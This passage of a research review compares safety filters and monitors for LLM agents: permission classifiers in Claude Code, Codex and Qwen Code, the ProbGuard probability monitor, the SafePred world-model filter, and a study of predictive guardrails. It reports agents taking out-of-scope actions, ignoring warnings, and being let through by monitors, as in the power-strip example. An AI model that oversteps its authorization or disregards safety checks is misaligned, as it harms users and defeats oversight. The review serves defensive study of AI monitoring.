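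The studies also differ in what they count as a failure. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two other programming agents, Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, but 24 actions are too few to show whether it had improved. In two repeat runs on the same actions, it missed 10 and 16, so its verdict on a given action depends partly on chance.

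Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted without mentioning whose, and the answer key permitted only the user's own. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and put the same actions to the filters again:

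| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Ji and colleagues say they made their answer key by mechanically applying the limits in the request. The later study suggests that many of the benchmark's misses were failures to guess a limit that nobody had stated. They still count as misses by Anthropic's standard, because its classifier is supposed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user agrees.

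Stating the rule helped the agents even more than the filters did. In 384 complete reruns with the rule in the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of each rule beforehand, the difficulty Amodei and colleagues raised in 2016 about listing every possible failure.

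Even a filter that is given the rule may lack the facts to apply it. For example, a command to cancel a job contains the job's number but not its owner. In tests of nine language models as filters, with the rules stated, the filters missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they received only the commands and 4% when they also received the output of earlier commands. The robot had the same problem when its camera couldn't show whether a bottle was full. Engineers could easily give a filter the output of earlier commands, but Anthropic withholds it from its classifier to protect the classifier from malicious instructions.

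A filter can also have the rule and the facts but let its risk rating override them. Codex rates how well the user has authorized an action and how much harm the action could do. With the rules stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky.

### Probabilities from recorded runs

Unlike these classifiers, the method in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, calculates a failure probability. Engineers choose a few true-or-false statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state. The researchers record many runs of the agent and count how often it moves from one state to another. These counts give the probabilities for a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

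Some dangerous moves may never occur in the records. To avoid giving them a probability of zero, the method adds one imaginary observation of every move that is physically possible:

estimated probability = (times observed + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible next states)

This gives a slip rate of 1/22, or about 0.045, for the robot that took 20 fast steps on the ledge without slipping, with two possible outcomes per step. That is close to the true rate of 0.05, but 20 slow steps without a slip would give the same estimate, which is about 45 times the true rate of 0.001. With so few real observations, the estimate comes almost entirely from the imaginary observation.

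While the agent works, model checking computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state onward. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. In one example, an agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, naming the rule and the predicted risk. The agent can ignore the warning, but a stricter setting stops the agent instead.

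The chain reflects the agent's recorded behavior, whereas most shields assume the agent will behave as safely as it can. Its estimate is therefore closer to a true failure probability, but it goes out of date when the policy changes. Wang and colleagues record the runs beforehand and don't update the chain during use. Because training changes the policy, engineers would have to keep collecting new runs.

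The researchers tested the method on simulated household agents and simulated driving, not on agents that use computers. In the household tasks, warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 94% but lowered task completion more than warnings did. In seven driving scenarios, the loosest threshold raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds before a violation to 0.01 seconds, which is too late to be useful. The researchers proved that the calculated probability will be close to the true one with enough recorded runs, but they used only 30 runs per driving scenario, far fewer than the proof requires.

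Engineers would need a short list of statements that covers everything relevant to safety to apply the method to an office computer. That may be possible for a narrow job, such as managing backups, but it is hard to imagine for an agent that can run any command.

### Predicting consequences in words

A language model can predict consequences without such a list. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a world model, meaning that it describes in ordinary language what an action would lead to. Suppose an agent is setting up a programming project and is about to change the computer's main installation of Python. This would solve the immediate problem, but other programs that depend on the old version could stop working later.

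Before each action, SafePred's world model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any policies the action would violate. A fixed formula turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action, explains the risk to the agent and has it revise its plan.

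Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm contains tasks in ordinary computer programs, and WASP contains web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages. HarmonyGuard is an earlier filter that evaluates the current situation without predicting later ones.

| Protection | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: task completed | WASP: followed policies | WASP: task completed |
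|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred was the safest and also completed the most tasks, which is unusual for a filter. It is less clear that predicting distant consequences was the reason. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the unprotected agent already followed the policies 93.2% of the time. SafePred and the general safety prompt both raised this to 100%, though agents with the prompt completed hardly any of these tasks. The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, the same as on the whole benchmark, but its other figures imply about 25%, barely more than the unprotected agent's 22.7%.

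SafePred was also only slightly better at judging single actions. On recorded WASP runs, it labeled 90.6% of steps correctly, against 89.4% for a language model trained to apply written safety policies, and it raised more false alarms (4.5% against 2.5%). Much of its advantage may therefore come from the feedback and revised plans. When Chen and colleagues removed the explanation of the risk, agents completed far fewer tasks with long-term risks but still followed the policies.

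### When predictions do not help

Several other filters from 2026, including DreamGuard, SafeMCP, JANUS and SeerGuard, use world models to predict harm. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the predictions themselves make such systems safer. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could ask a world model about an action but could ignore the answer. In the third, the world model checked each eligible action and the filter blocked actions the model predicted to be too risky, as SafePred does.

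The main comparison used four agent models in two simulated environments. For digital office work, the table gives a safety score out of 100, with the task-completion score in brackets. For household tasks, it gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the benchmark confirmed it did so safely.

| Agent model | Digital: none | Digital: advice | Digital: blocking | Household: none | Household: advice | Household: blocking |
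|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 (83.6) | 73.4 (84.4) | 85.1 (82.4) | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 (88.1) | 70.1 (88.2) | 72.2 (88.2) | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 (85.7) | 62.5 (84.2) | 74.5 (77.3) | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 (89.8) | 75.1 (83.3) | 78.3 (85.2) | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four models on digital tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less of the work. On household tasks it helped only Gemini. Advice made little consistent difference anywhere. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since Zhao and colleagues report three separate safety scores for Qwen without predictions, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8.

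Agents made poor use of optional advice. They asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but they switched from an unsafe action to a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases. In household tasks they seldom asked, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did.

Blocking also increased the average number of tokens processed per task, from about 135,000 to 850,000 (6.3 times as many) on digital tasks and roughly threefold on household tasks. Each blocked action requires a revised proposal and another prediction, and every prediction involves rereading much of the history.

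To measure the predictions themselves, Zhao and colleagues gave seven world models the beginnings of recorded runs and had them predict whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would be risky. The later action was up to five actions further on in digital tasks and up to two in household tasks. Overall accuracy was often fairly high because most actions are safe, but the models missed many of the risky ones. Several did much worse on later actions than on the proposed one. Later actions are harder to predict because the model has to foresee the agent's choices as well as their effects.

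Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions to test whether their content mattered. With Qwen as the agent on digital tasks, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered the completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM showed a similar pattern, but Gemini became less safe. The researchers conclude that safety gains can persist without valid predictions, because the agent does not faithfully use their content.

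These results show that the explanation contributed little to safety, but they do not show that the risk estimate also contributed little. Four of the five kinds of corruption changed only the information accompanying the prediction and left the classification of the action as risky or safe intact. The filter could still block actions that the world model classified as risky, so it is not surprising that much of the benefit remained. Agents without a useful explanation completed less work, presumably because they had to guess what was wrong with a blocked action.

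The fifth kind reversed the judgement, so that the filter blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Since most actions are safe, a reversed filter blocks nearly everything. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score is uninformative without the completion score.

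Better predictions helped one of the three models tested. Zhao and colleagues replaced the world model with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where they ran each proposed action and checked the outcome. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and it completed slightly more work, while Qwen and GLM did no better than with the world model's predictions. Every model still committed some violations, because testing one action doesn't show what the agent will do next.

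One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent an accident. The agent wanted to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The filter blocked this and advised switching the strip off, but the simulation did not allow that. The agent then proposed pouring again while the strip was still live. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the filter let the agent pour.
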